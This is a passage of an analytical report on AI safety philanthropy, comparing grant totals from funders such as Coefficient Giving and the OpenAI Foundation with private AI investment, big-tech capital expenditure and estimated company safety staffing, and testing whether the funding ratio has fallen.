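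Coefficient Giving is also trying to attract other donors, both to increase total funding and because it says Good Ventures is a poor fit for some grantees, such as conservative groups that work on AI policy. A European policy group may similarly be more persuasive if it has European donors. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so another donor's dollar can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving estimates that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant. It does not publish the calculation in the article, and it has an interest in attracting these donors.

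Coefficient Giving's work with other donors makes double counting more likely. In 2025, it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes, and its partnerships team advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. If those donors report their gifts separately, the same money could appear in both their totals and Coefficient Giving's.

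### Plans for 2026

Even the funder's own forecasts of AI safety giving have been unreliable. In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time creating new organizations that would need large grants later. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to commit nearly three times as much as in 2025.

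A few very large grants explain much of the change. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also agreed to give Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Together these three grants total about $298 million, almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. It also moved faster on smaller grants. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

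These grants run for several years, so payments in 2026 will be well below $1 billion. Spreading just the Redwood and Epoch AI grants evenly over their terms would move about $80 million from the first year to later ones.

A funder's pledges can far exceed the grants it has made. Coefficient Giving pledged $1 billion for 2026 to global health programs recommended by GiveWell, but it had granted about $373 million of that by the end of November, according to Reid. It may have planned to grant the rest in December or later, but counting the pledge as money paid would have overstated its giving at that point by more than $600 million.

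The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has announced even larger sums. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion, either during 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), or over the next year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

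Only part of the $1 billion will go to AI safety, because it also covers medical research, jobs and community programs, and the resilience program includes making AI products safer for children and preparing for natural disease outbreaks. By the summer of 2026, the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants. At that rate, the total for the year would be roughly $250 million or more, but some of it would fall outside a strict definition of AI safety.

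The foundation has little history of giving on this scale. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to Berkeley for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits through a program for community organizations, which does not count as AI safety funding. The foundation would be paying others to make OpenAI's technology safe, but its money comes from its stake in OpenAI, worth around $130 billion, so its future giving depends on the company's success.

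Other funders plan to expand too. Macroscopic Ventures intends to give $100 million in 2026, and Schmidt Sciences may give about $20 million to AI safety. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, which suggests Longview directed about $177 million in six months, though not all of it to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give between $20 million and $40 million, roughly the same as in 2025. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is also helping to finance Lightcone Commons, a new $20 million grant program, along with Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone Commons' grants may overlap with those donors' own totals.

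The AI Index does not yet have an investment figure for 2026, so it is too early to calculate that year's ratio. If Coefficient Giving commits exactly $1 billion, private investment would have to reach about $980 billion, almost three times its 2025 level, to bring the ratio back down to 0.102%.

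## Grants compared with data center spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $416 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, more than the $344.7 billion that investors put into private AI companies. AI safety grants that year equaled 0.10% to 0.12% of the four companies' capital expenditure, about twice the share in 2023. But much of the capital expenditure in earlier years was unrelated to AI, so the change in this share doesn't reliably show whether safety grants have grown as fast as spending on AI.

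### Spending by the four companies

The $416 billion total comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by Charles Fitzgerald, an investor and consultant. The total includes equipment that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. The table gives capex in billions of dollars for selected years.

| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
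|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | | | | 24 |
| 2019 | | | | | 72 (estimate) |
| 2020 | | | | | 94 |
| 2022 (cash only) | 31.5 | | | 24.8 | 151 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 52–57 (estimate) | 28 | 41 | 154–159 (estimate) |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 84 | 39.2 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 134.7 | 72.2 | 118 | 416 |
| 2026 (planned) | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Alphabet's figures through 2025 come from its filings, and Meta reported its own 2024 figure. The other company figures for 2023 and 2024 were calculated from growth rates in Platformonomics.

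Amazon's 2023 spending is estimated here from later figures. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), spent $96.5 billion in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, so it spent about $53 billion in 2024. That was double its 2023 spending, which was therefore about $27 billion. The rest of Amazon spent about $30 billion in 2024. If it spent $25 billion to $30 billion in 2023, Amazon's total that year was between $52 billion and $57 billion.

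The earliest totals are less reliable. The 2015 and 2020 totals come from the chart site Voronoi. Its 2024 total is 11% lower than the one above, probably because it leaves out finance leases, so its older totals may be somewhat low too. The 2019 estimate assumes spending grew at a steady rate between 2015 and 2020. For 2022, Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $158 billion for a group that apparently includes Oracle, so the table's figure is that total minus Oracle's $6.7 billion.

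Companies also define capex differently. Epoch AI, which compiled capex figures from the filings of these four companies and Oracle, notes that Alphabet reports only cash purchases. Microsoft adds finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Its 2025 total of $118 billion includes $83.1 billion in cash purchases and $29 billion in finance leases. Unpaid equipment probably accounts for most of the remaining $6 billion. Counting only cash purchases would lower the four-company total to about $376 billion and raise the ratio of grants to capex by about a tenth.

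Capex also excludes some data centers built for these companies. For example, Meta owns 20% of a $27 billion data center project in Louisiana, and outside investors own the rest. Meta will pay to use the buildings, but those payments are operating costs, not capex.

The plans for 2026 grew during the year. In February, Angelo (2026) put the four companies' combined plans at more than $630 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put them at $720 billion to $745 billion by July. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because capacity from other companies was delayed, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. The combined total was then $720 billion to $740 billion.

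The companies spent over $515 billion of this in the first nine months. To meet their plans, they would need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with more than $210 billion in the third.

The latest plans imply growth of 73% to 78% over 2025, close to the 72% a year that Epoch AI measured for its five companies between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. The plans in February implied only about 51%, so a forecast based on them would have been much too low.

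### The AI Index figure for Google

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), reported $91.4 billion of capital expenditures for 2025 in its annual filing, and its finance chief gave the same figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Stanford HAI incorrectly writes in the 2026 AI Index that Google reported more than $150 billion.

Alphabet's balance sheet is consistent with the company having bought $91.4 billion of property and equipment in 2025. It started the year with $171.0 billion, after depreciation. Adding the purchases and a $4.8 billion rise in property and equipment received but not yet paid for, then subtracting $21.1 billion of depreciation, gives $246.1 billion. Alphabet reported $246.6 billion at the end of the year. Purchases of $150 billion would have brought the total to about $305 billion.

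The AI Index's capex chart extends to 2026, so the $150 billion figure for Alphabet may be a forecast mistaken for the 2025 result. When Alphabet announced its 2025 results, it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Using $150 billion for Alphabet would raise the four-company total to about $475 billion and lower the ratio of grants to capex by about an eighth.

### How much of the spending is for AI

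There is no reliable yearly estimate of AI's share of capital spending. Epoch AI found that company earnings calls broadly support the view that AI is driving the growth in this spending, but it found no figure for the share that goes to AI infrastructure. Amazon, for example, said that a $59.3 billion increase in its purchases over the year to March 2026 "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence", but did not say how much of the increase or the total was for AI.

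Amazon has the most spending that is clearly unrelated to data centers. About $38 billion of its 2025 capex was outside AWS and paid for assets such as warehouses, trucks and satellites. AWS accounted for 72% of Amazon's capex that year but only 44% over a ten-year period, according to Fitzgerald. Counting all of Amazon's capex as data center spending would therefore be a proportionally larger overstatement for earlier years.

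Offices are a smaller part of Alphabet's recent spending than technical infrastructure, which includes servers, networks and data centers. At the end of 2025, its office space had cost $48.3 billion, compared with $203.7 billion for its technical infrastructure, according to filing data from edgar.tools (2026). During the year, the value of its office space rose by only about $3 billion, while that of its technical infrastructure rose by $62 billion.

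Separating AI from other computing within a data center is much harder. Alphabet uses its infrastructure for search, YouTube, cloud customers and AI research. Some uses of AI also have little to do with the systems that worry safety donors. For example, a server that uses AI to select advertisements may not help anyone build a more advanced system.

A rough range for AI spending in 2025 is about $260 billion to $378 billion, or 62% to 91% of the four-company total. The higher figure, a reasonable upper limit, excludes only Amazon's spending outside AWS. The lower figure comes from subtracting the companies' entire 2023 spending, about $156 billion, as a stand-in for non-AI spending. The same method gives $95 billion for 2024, or 38% of that year's total. It is crude because some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, which pushes the estimates down, while other spending has probably grown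 since then, which pushes them up.

Total capex before about 2023 is a poor measure of AI spending. It included spending on warehouses for online shopping and data centers for ordinary cloud services, which could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Even in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, AWS and Meta cut their capex, and Alphabet's grew by only 2%, down from 28% the year before, according to filing data from edgar.tools. Microsoft's, by contrast, grew by 45%.

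The companies spent some money on AI in those years, since Google had been developing its own AI chips for about a decade by 2026. But their total capex of $24 billion in 2015 doesn't show whether they spent $1 billion or $5 billion on AI, and the ratio of grants to AI capex would be five times as high at $1 billion as at $5 billion.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding capex to private investment would overstate the money going into AI, because some of what AI companies raise pays for the data centers counted in capex.

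Adding private investment to data center capex can count the same dollar twice. If an investor buys $1 of new shares in OpenAI, private investment rises by $1. If OpenAI then spends that dollar renting computers from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, and the provider uses it to buy servers for a new data center, capex also rises by $1. The sum of the two totals rises by $2, although the investor supplied only $1 and the provider bought only $1 worth of servers.

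The leading AI companies' spending on computing power is mostly rent for cloud capacity. A Stanford HAI chart appears to show that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025, up from $5.8 billion in 2024, and that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, up from $2.5 billion. Most of this probably went to the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

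Together, OpenAI and Anthropic spent $23.1 billion on computing power in 2025, equal to 6.7% of private investment and 5.6% of the four companies' capex. Not all of that money came from investors, because both companies had billions of dollars in revenue from customers. However, the total excludes many smaller AI companies that also use investors' money to rent computers.

The money can also start with a cloud provider. In 2025, Amazon invested $2.7 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If Anthropic used this money to rent computers from AWS, and AWS used the rent to buy servers, the same dollars would appear in both totals.

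Subtracting each year's rent would not remove the double counting, because a cloud provider usually buys servers before anyone rents them. The rent it receives in 2025 may cover equipment it bought in 2023. OpenAI may also raise money in one year and spend it in another. The amounts could become much larger, since OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle that starts in 2027. The contract averages $60 billion a year, almost four times what OpenAI spent on computing power in 2025.

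Private investment and the four companies' capex totaled $761 billion in 2025, and grants equaled 0.057% to 0.065% of that. Subtracting the entire $23.1 billion would change this ratio by about 3%, so the known double counting was small. The larger problem is that the total combines money raised with money spent and so measures neither. The two ratios are better reported separately.

### The ratios

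The table below compares the ratio of grants to capex with the main funding ratio. Both ratios are this report's calculations, with 2023 capex taken as $156 billion.

| Year | AI safety philanthropy | Capex | Share of capex | Share of private investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million (spending) | $24 billion | 0.014% | 0.02–0.03% |
| 2019 | $62.1 million (approvals) | $72 billion | 0.086% | 0.107% |
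| 2023 | $80.3 million | $156 billion | 0.051% | 0.077% |
| 2025 | $430–495 million | $416 billion | 0.103–0.119% | 0.12–0.14% |

Both ratios rose between 2015 and 2019, fell between 2019 and 2023, and rose again by 2025. Part of the first rise comes from comparing grant money spent in 2015 with grants approved in 2019. Counting grants awarded in 2015 instead gives 0.028% of capex, which means the ratio to capex tripled by 2019 rather than growing sixfold.

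Whether grants fell relative to capex and private investment between 2019 and 2023 depends on how Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, is counted. If the 2019 grants are spread over their terms, they equal 0.040% of capex and 0.049% of private investment, and both ratios rise between 2019 and 2023. This comparison is also inexact because the 2023 figure still counts commitments in full.

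The rise in the ratio of grants to capex between 2023 and 2025 is more certain. The 2025 total may include kinds of grants that McAleese's 2023 count missed, but the ratio would have stayed flat only if donors had given about $161 million in 2023, twice what he counted.

Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from 0.067% to 0.084% of the four companies' capex, even though capex grew by 66%. As a share of private investment, the commitments fell slightly.

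The ratio of grants to capex may rise again in 2026. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion and the four companies spend as planned, its grants alone will equal about 0.14% of capex. But companies pay out most capex during the year, while funders pay out multi-year grants over several years.

Grants rose as a share of total capex, but they may have grown more slowly than spending on AI data centers. For example, if AI made up a fifth of capex in 2019 and four-fifths in 2025, grants would have fallen from 0.43% of AI capex to between 0.13% and 0.15%.

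The same problem affects the comparison between 2023 and 2025. Grants grew five- or sixfold while capex grew by a factor of 2.7, so the ratio of grants to AI capex would have fallen if AI's share of capex had more than roughly doubled. Assuming that share was between 62% and 91% in 2025, the 2023 share would have had to be below a threshold somewhere between 27% and 45% for the ratio to fall. A 2023 share that low is plausible because three of the four companies had barely begun to expand their spending by then.

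## Whether the ratio fell: the full series tested

The ratio of AI safety philanthropy to private investment in AI probably rose after 2023. It was 0.067% to 0.077% in 2023 and 0.125% to 0.144% in 2025, so it did not fall from tenths of a percent to far smaller fractions. The size of the rise is uncertain because the grant totals for 2024 and 2025 cover more than the total for 2023.

The table below gives the totals for each period. The private investment figures come from the 2026 edition of the AI Index, except those for 2015 and 2016, which are estimates. The ratios are calculated from these totals.

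| Year | Grants, low | Grants, high | Private investment | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | $6.7 million | $12–14 billion (estimate) | 0.024–0.056% |
| 2016 | $4.5 million | $6.6 million | $16–18 billion (estimate) | 0.025–0.041% |
| 2017 | $9 million | $39 million | $25.72 billion | 0.035–0.152% |
| 2018 | $9 million | $28 million | $43.10 billion | 0.021–0.065% |
| 2019 | $28.6 million | $62.1 million | $58.18 billion | 0.049–0.107% |
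| 2020 | $10 million | $50 million | $73.79 billion | 0.014–0.068% |
| 2021 | $46 million | $90 million | $145.40 billion | 0.032–0.062% |
| 2022 | $76 million | $117 million | $113.01 billion | 0.067–0.104% |
| 2023 | $70 million | $80.3 million | $104.34 billion | 0.067–0.077% |
| 2024 | $203 million | $272 million | $151.48 billion | 0.134–0.180% |
| 2025 | $430 million | $495 million | $344.66 billion | 0.125–0.144% |

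Many of the low and high totals come from different ways of counting the same grants, so they are not margins of error. For 2019 and 2021, the low total spreads large grants over their terms, while the high total counts them in full in the year of approval. The low total for 2017 leaves out Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the high total includes all of it. The high total for 2018 is based on the assumption that spending outside OpenAI doubled, and it includes a $10 million installment of the OpenAI grant.

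Some rows use estimates of the whole field. The low total for 2015 and the high total for 2016 are Farquhar's spending estimates, and the low total for 2016 excludes safety teams at AI companies. The 2020 range comes from Toby Ord. The low total for 2022 assumes that Open Philanthropy gave $50 million and that the FTX Future Fund paid only $15 million of what it had promised for AI safety.

The lowest ratio for 2025 is above the highest ratio for every year before 2024 except 2017. The 2017 ratio reaches 0.152% only if a three-year grant counts entirely in its first year. The 2021 row may be missing up to about $50 million in Open Philanthropy grants, but adding them all would still leave that year's highest ratio below 0.1%.

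### Where the much smaller figures come from

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* (2026) puts safety funding at 0.01% of spending on AI capabilities, a ratio of 1 to 10,000. Another copy of the page attributes this ratio to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The ratio of one to ten thousand does not fit Longterm Wiki's other figures. The wiki estimates safety funding at $150 million to $400 million a year, so at that ratio companies would be spending $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year on capabilities. The wiki's own figure for capabilities spending is over $100 billion a year. Its estimate of safety funding is 0.15% to 0.4% of $100 billion.

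The 10,000 to 1 ratio probably has a different numerator. *Safety Research & Resources* also compares the more than $100 billion that companies spend on building advanced AI with about $10 million of public-sector safety research, and $100 billion is 10,000 times $10 million. If the ratio comes from these figures, it leaves out philanthropy.

The same page lists AI safety funding as 0.0004% of world GDP and venture capital for AI startups as $131.5 billion in 2024. World GDP was roughly $110 trillion, so safety funding would be about $440 million, or 0.33% of the venture capital. That is more than 30 times the page's headline ratio.

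Another page from the same project, *Safety Spending at Scale*, counts $700 million to $1.25 billion a year as safety spending and puts capabilities investment at roughly 100 to 150 times that. Safety spending is then 0.67% to 1% of capabilities investment, though the page warns that this result depends heavily on what counts as safety spending. The project's estimates therefore range from 0.01% to 1%, and little of that difference is due to the year they describe.

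Each of these figures is an estimate for a single period, so none shows a fall by itself. A fall appears when someone compares one of them with an early estimate made by another method. The early ratios compare the whole field's spending with equity deals, while the late ratio of 0.01% apparently compares public research with company budgets. Farquhar's estimate for 2016 was 0.13% of a provisional count of startup deals, and adding the whole OpenAI grant brings the 2017 ratio on the same measure to 0.52%. The apparent drop to 0.01% is 92% from the 2016 ratio and 98% from the 2017 ratio.

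### Choices that produce a fall

The AI Index can also produce a fall if one chooses the grants carelessly. The table below compares four ways of counting them.

| Grants counted | Earlier ratio | Ratio in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 total, assumed unchanged since | 0.077% (2023) | 0.023% | −70% |
| All funders, with the Buterin gift whole in 2021 | 0.519% (2021) | 0.125–0.144% | −72% to −76% |
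| Coefficient Giving's stated commitments | 0.111% (2024) | 0.102% | −8% |
| All funders listed | 0.077% (2023) | 0.125–0.144% | +62% to +87% |

Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025, more than four times what all the funders in the 2023 count gave. Dividing the 2023 grant total by 2025 investment therefore gives a ratio that is too low, 0.023%. The mistake is easy to make because new investment figures come out every year, while a total for grants exists only if somebody adds them up.

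If the technical team's $46 million is mistaken for Coefficient Giving's whole AI safety budget in 2024, the organization's ratio also seems to fall that year, by 31%, from 0.044% to 0.030%.

Counting the full $665 million of Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 brings that year's ratio to several tenths of a percent. The ratio then falls by 80% in 2022, before the surge in investment that is usually blamed for the decline, and it still rises after 2023.

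Coefficient Giving's own totals show only a small decline, and they start in 2024.

### Growth in grants and growth in investment

The ratio changes by the growth in grants divided by the growth in investment. From 2023 to 2025:

- Grants grew by a factor of 5.35 to 6.16 ($430 million to $495 million ÷ $80.3 million).
- Investment grew by a factor of 3.30 ($344.66 billion ÷ $104.34 billion).
- The ratio therefore grew by a factor of 1.62 to 1.87, from 0.077% to between 0.125% and 0.144%.

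On these totals, the ratio rose because grants grew faster than investment. The usual account is right that the investment boom pushed the ratio down sharply. If grants had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen to 0.023%. The growth in grants alone would have raised it to between 0.41% and 0.47%.

The two years were very different. The next table divides the low and high totals for 2024 by the $80.3 million for 2023. For 2025, it compares the low total with the 2024 low and the high total with the 2024 high.

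| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in grants | 2.5 to 3.4 times | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Growth in investment | 1.45 times | 2.28 times |
| Change in the ratio | +74% to +133% | −7% to −20% |

All of the increase came in 2024, and the ratio probably fell slightly in 2025. The source of the grant totals also changes in 2024, which may have contributed to the increase.

### The change of scope after 2023

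The 2023 total covers published grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (with Lightspeed Grants) and the Long-Term Future Fund. The later totals use Coefficient Giving's own figures and add Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and, in the high count, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Some of these funders were already active in 2023, so adding them only to the later years exaggerates the growth.

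The added funders explain only part of the rise. Without them, AI safety funding in 2025 was about $383 million, from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. That is 0.111% of private investment, 44% above the 2023 ratio.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures also changed in a smaller way. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies each grantee by its work over the previous two years, because many earlier grantees had recently moved mainly or entirely into AI. A grantee counted under AI safety in 2025 might therefore have been classified differently a few years earlier. The page's author would be surprised if corrections moved any category's share by more than a few percent, or about $1 million of the $34 million total.

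A harder problem is that the 2023 count lists $46 million from Coefficient Giving, but the organization's own total for that year, if it published one, might be higher. Coefficient Giving would have had to commit about $106 million in 2023, 2.3 times the published count, for its ratio to match the 0.102% of 2025.

The gap could be even larger. In 2024, the technical team's $46 million was 27% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments. If the $46 million counted for 2023 was also 27% of the full amount, the organization committed $168 million that year too. The three funders' ratio would then have fallen by 43%, from 0.194% in 2023 to 0.111% in 2025.

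This assumption is probably too pessimistic, because the 2023 count already covers more than a technical team's budget. It includes grants outside technical research, such as $6.9 million for Epoch. The ratio may have fallen moderately since 2023, but even under this assumption it would still be above a tenth of a percent in 2025.

### How the AI Index revises past years

The denominator, private investment, has changed too, because each edition of the AI Index can revise earlier years. The table below gives the figures in billions of dollars. The 2022 edition's figure comes from Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022).

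| Edition | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 93.5 | | | |
| 2023 | 125.36 | 91.86 | | |
| 2024 | 132.36 | 103.40 | 95.99 | |
| 2025 | 145.40 | 113.01 | 104.34 | 150.79 |
| 2026 | 145.40 | 113.01 | 104.34 | 151.48 |

The figure for investment in 2021 is now 56% higher than when it was first reported. The figures for later years have risen by 23% for 2022, 9% for 2023 and less than 0.5% for 2024. Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, attributes such increases to Quid's growing database.

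If a startup raised $200 million in 2021 but Quid had no record of the company until 2024, Quid adds the $200 million to the total for 2021, the year of the deal. Quid identifies AI companies by their descriptions, so when a software company starts calling itself an AI business, its earlier funding may also be added to the totals for past years, even though none of its investors thought they were investing in AI at the time.

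The latest revision added 12 deals and $0.69 billion to the 2024 figures. Kariuki counts 3,526 private investment events in 2024, and Stanford HAI, writing a year later, counts 3,538 for the same year. Three of the added deals were worth between $100 million and $500 million, one was worth between $50 million and $100 million, six were worth less than $50 million, and two had no disclosed value.

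The figures for 2017 to 2023, by contrast, are identical in the 2025 and 2026 editions. As the database grew, newly added deals would probably have changed the figure for at least one of those seven years, so the 2026 edition may repeat the older figures. If so, it could be missing some 2023 deals of a kind that it would now include for 2025. That would make the 2023 ratio slightly too high and the rise since then slightly too small.

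Using different editions for different years can reverse the apparent trend. The $90 million of grants approved in 2021 equals 0.096% of investment in the 2022 edition but 0.062% in the 2026 edition. The 2023 ratio is 0.077% in the 2026 edition. Comparing that with the 2021 ratio from the 2022 edition gives a fall of 20%, while using the 2026 edition for both years gives a rise of 24%.

Old figures also remain in use. The blog post *Tracking AI Investment* (2025) gives $91.9 billion for 2022, 19% less than the figure in the AI Index's 2025 edition. The gap can be much larger for corporate investment, the broader measure that includes acquisitions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing the 2021 edition, put the 2020 total at $67.9 billion, while the current figure is $221.87 billion. Companies added to the data since then are unlikely to explain a tripling on their own. Minority stakes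 and public offerings make up about $108 billion of the current total, so Quid may also have changed how it counts them.

Quid may also raise the 2025 figure, which is new. If it eventually raised that figure by 56%, as it did for 2021, the 2025 ratio would be 0.080% to 0.092%, still higher than the 2023 ratio of 0.077%.

### The Georgetown series and other counts of investment

CSET, the Georgetown think tank whose grant funding is part of the numerator, publishes a separate investment series through its Emerging Technology Observatory. The series uses Crunchbase, a commercial database, instead of Quid. *Country AI Activity Metrics* counts a company as an AI company if it meets either of two criteria, a deliberately broad approach. Crunchbase has gaps, especially for companies with a low public profile.

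The series differs slightly in scope from private investment in the AI Index. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), it covers only equity, so it leaves out debt, which Quid includes. It also includes mergers and acquisitions, which the AI Index counts only in its corporate total. In its October 2025 edition, which covers 2015 to 2024, Our World in Data describes the series as venture capital and similar investment but warns that large acquisitions can distort a year's total. The 2026 edition covers 2016 to 2025. Combining the two editions would cover all eleven years but could introduce another change of scope.

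According to Our World in Data, around 40% of the total comes from deals of undisclosed size, whose values CSET estimates. If that means 40% of the money, the choice between disclosed and estimated investment has a large effect on the ratio. For example, $80 million of grants is 0.08% of $100 billion in estimated investment, but 0.133% of the $60 billion that would have a disclosed value. The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes both amounts, so a trend based on its data should use the same one throughout.

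The source also marks some years' data as incomplete. If the latest year is missing investment deals, that year's ratio will be too high, which could hide a fall.

The Georgetown series would show a fall in the ratio between 2023 and 2024 only if investment in the series grew faster than grants. The low grant total for 2024 is 2.5 times the high total for 2023, so investment would have had to rise by more than 153% in a year. In the AI Index, it rose by 45%. The result is less secure for the longer comparison, which runs to 2025. If Coefficient Giving's 2023 grants are put at the pessimistic $168 million, the three funders' grants grew by only 89% by 2025, and any investment series that grew faster would show a fall.

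Dealroom, another data company, counted $110 billion of investment in "AI-first" companies in 2024, up 62% from the year before, according to Startups Magazine's *AI investments surged 62% to $110 billion in 2024* (2025). That implies about $68 billion in 2023. Using these figures, the ratio rose from 0.118% in 2023 to between 0.185% and 0.247% in 2024. Both ratios are higher than those based on the AI Index because Dealroom counts less investment, but the ratio rises in both series.

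### Narrower denominators

Private investment in AI includes investment in makers of electric cars and accounting software, so a narrower denominator may be closer to what safety donors worry about. The AI Index reports two narrower figures for 2025.

| Denominator for 2025 | Amount | Ratio for all funders |
|---|---|---|
| All private investment | $344.7 billion | 0.12–0.14% |
| Generative AI | $170.9 billion | 0.25–0.29% |
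| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 0.30–0.35% |

Companies that build large AI models could belong in both of the narrower categories, so adding the two together could count the same investment twice. "Infrastructure, models, research and governance" is the largest of Stanford HAI's 25 business areas, far ahead of data management at $31.6 billion. But it combines several kinds of business, and Stanford HAI advises against treating it as a precise measure of any of them. "Governance" could include companies that sell tools for making AI safer, which would put some safety spending in the denominator.

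These ratios are a few tenths of a percent, the level usually given for the years before 2023. Comparing them with the broader AI Index ratios for those years would make funding seem to have risen several times over relative to investment, which would be as misleading as the opposite comparison.

The ratio of grants to generative AI investment fell steeply in 2023, rose in 2024, and returned to about its 2023 level in 2025. Kariuki puts generative AI investment at $33.9 billion in 2024, which implies $28.6 billion in 2023. Grants were 0.24% to 0.28% of generative AI investment in 2023 and 0.25% to 0.29% in 2025.

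The 2024 ratio depends on which edition's figure for generative AI investment is used. The original figure, $33.9 billion, gives a ratio of 0.60% to 0.80% and makes the $170.9 billion for 2025 an increase of about 400%. But Stanford HAI describes the increase as over 200%, which would fit a revised 2024 figure of up to $57 billion. At $57 billion, the ratio would be 0.36% to 0.48%. Total private investment for 2024 barely changed between the two editions, so a revision this large would mean Quid had moved existing deals into the generative AI category. It may have done the same for 2023, in which case the true ratio for that year was lower than calculated and the 2025 ratio could be above it.

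## Safety spending outside philanthropy, and what the ratio shows

Philanthropy probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI safety spending in 2023. AI companies employed their own safety researchers and funded outside grants, and governments paid for research and testing. Including company and government spending raises the 2023 ratio of safety funding to private AI investment from 0.077% to between about 0.18% and 0.25%.

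### Safety teams at AI companies

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so Stephen McAleese estimated what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. He multiplied each team's size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He chose to double it after looking at the tax returns of two nonprofits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

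| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

His estimate for all four companies is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This range is narrower than the four rows' ranges added together because he is unlikely to have guessed too low, or too high, for every company. His cost per employee for Anthropic is less than twice the salary he gives. Using twice the salary, $720,000, would add about $3 million for a team of 25.

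The estimate is now badly out of date. It lists 164 employees at Anthropic and about 3,150 at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind together. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Conjecture 10. At the costs per person he used earlier, those 95 people would cost $48 million a year. He based the staff numbers partly on the teams' published research and acknowledged that they could be too low because the companies were growing fast.

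A count from March 2026 is much higher. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of a Bloomberg column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI. In the column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI systems more powerful.

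OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define its measure. Olson also mentions chatbots' errors and their effects on mental health, which suggests that she counts more than preventing catastrophes as safety. At McAleese's costs per person, the 373 people Olson counts would cost roughly $190 million to $225 million a year.

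Even that figure could be far too low, because the method allows for little more computing than a nonprofit would use. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $23 billion on computing power in 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows what share their safety teams used, but 1% would add $230 million, as much as the entire staff estimate.

Publication counts are a poor measure of how much AI companies spend on safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind. Finke had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety, and found that the share about safety rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But the data omitted a separate Anthropic blog devoted to alignment research, and one reader objected that companies publish little of their work on improving their best language models. A company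 that stopped publishing its other research could therefore appear more focused on safety even if it cut its safety budget.

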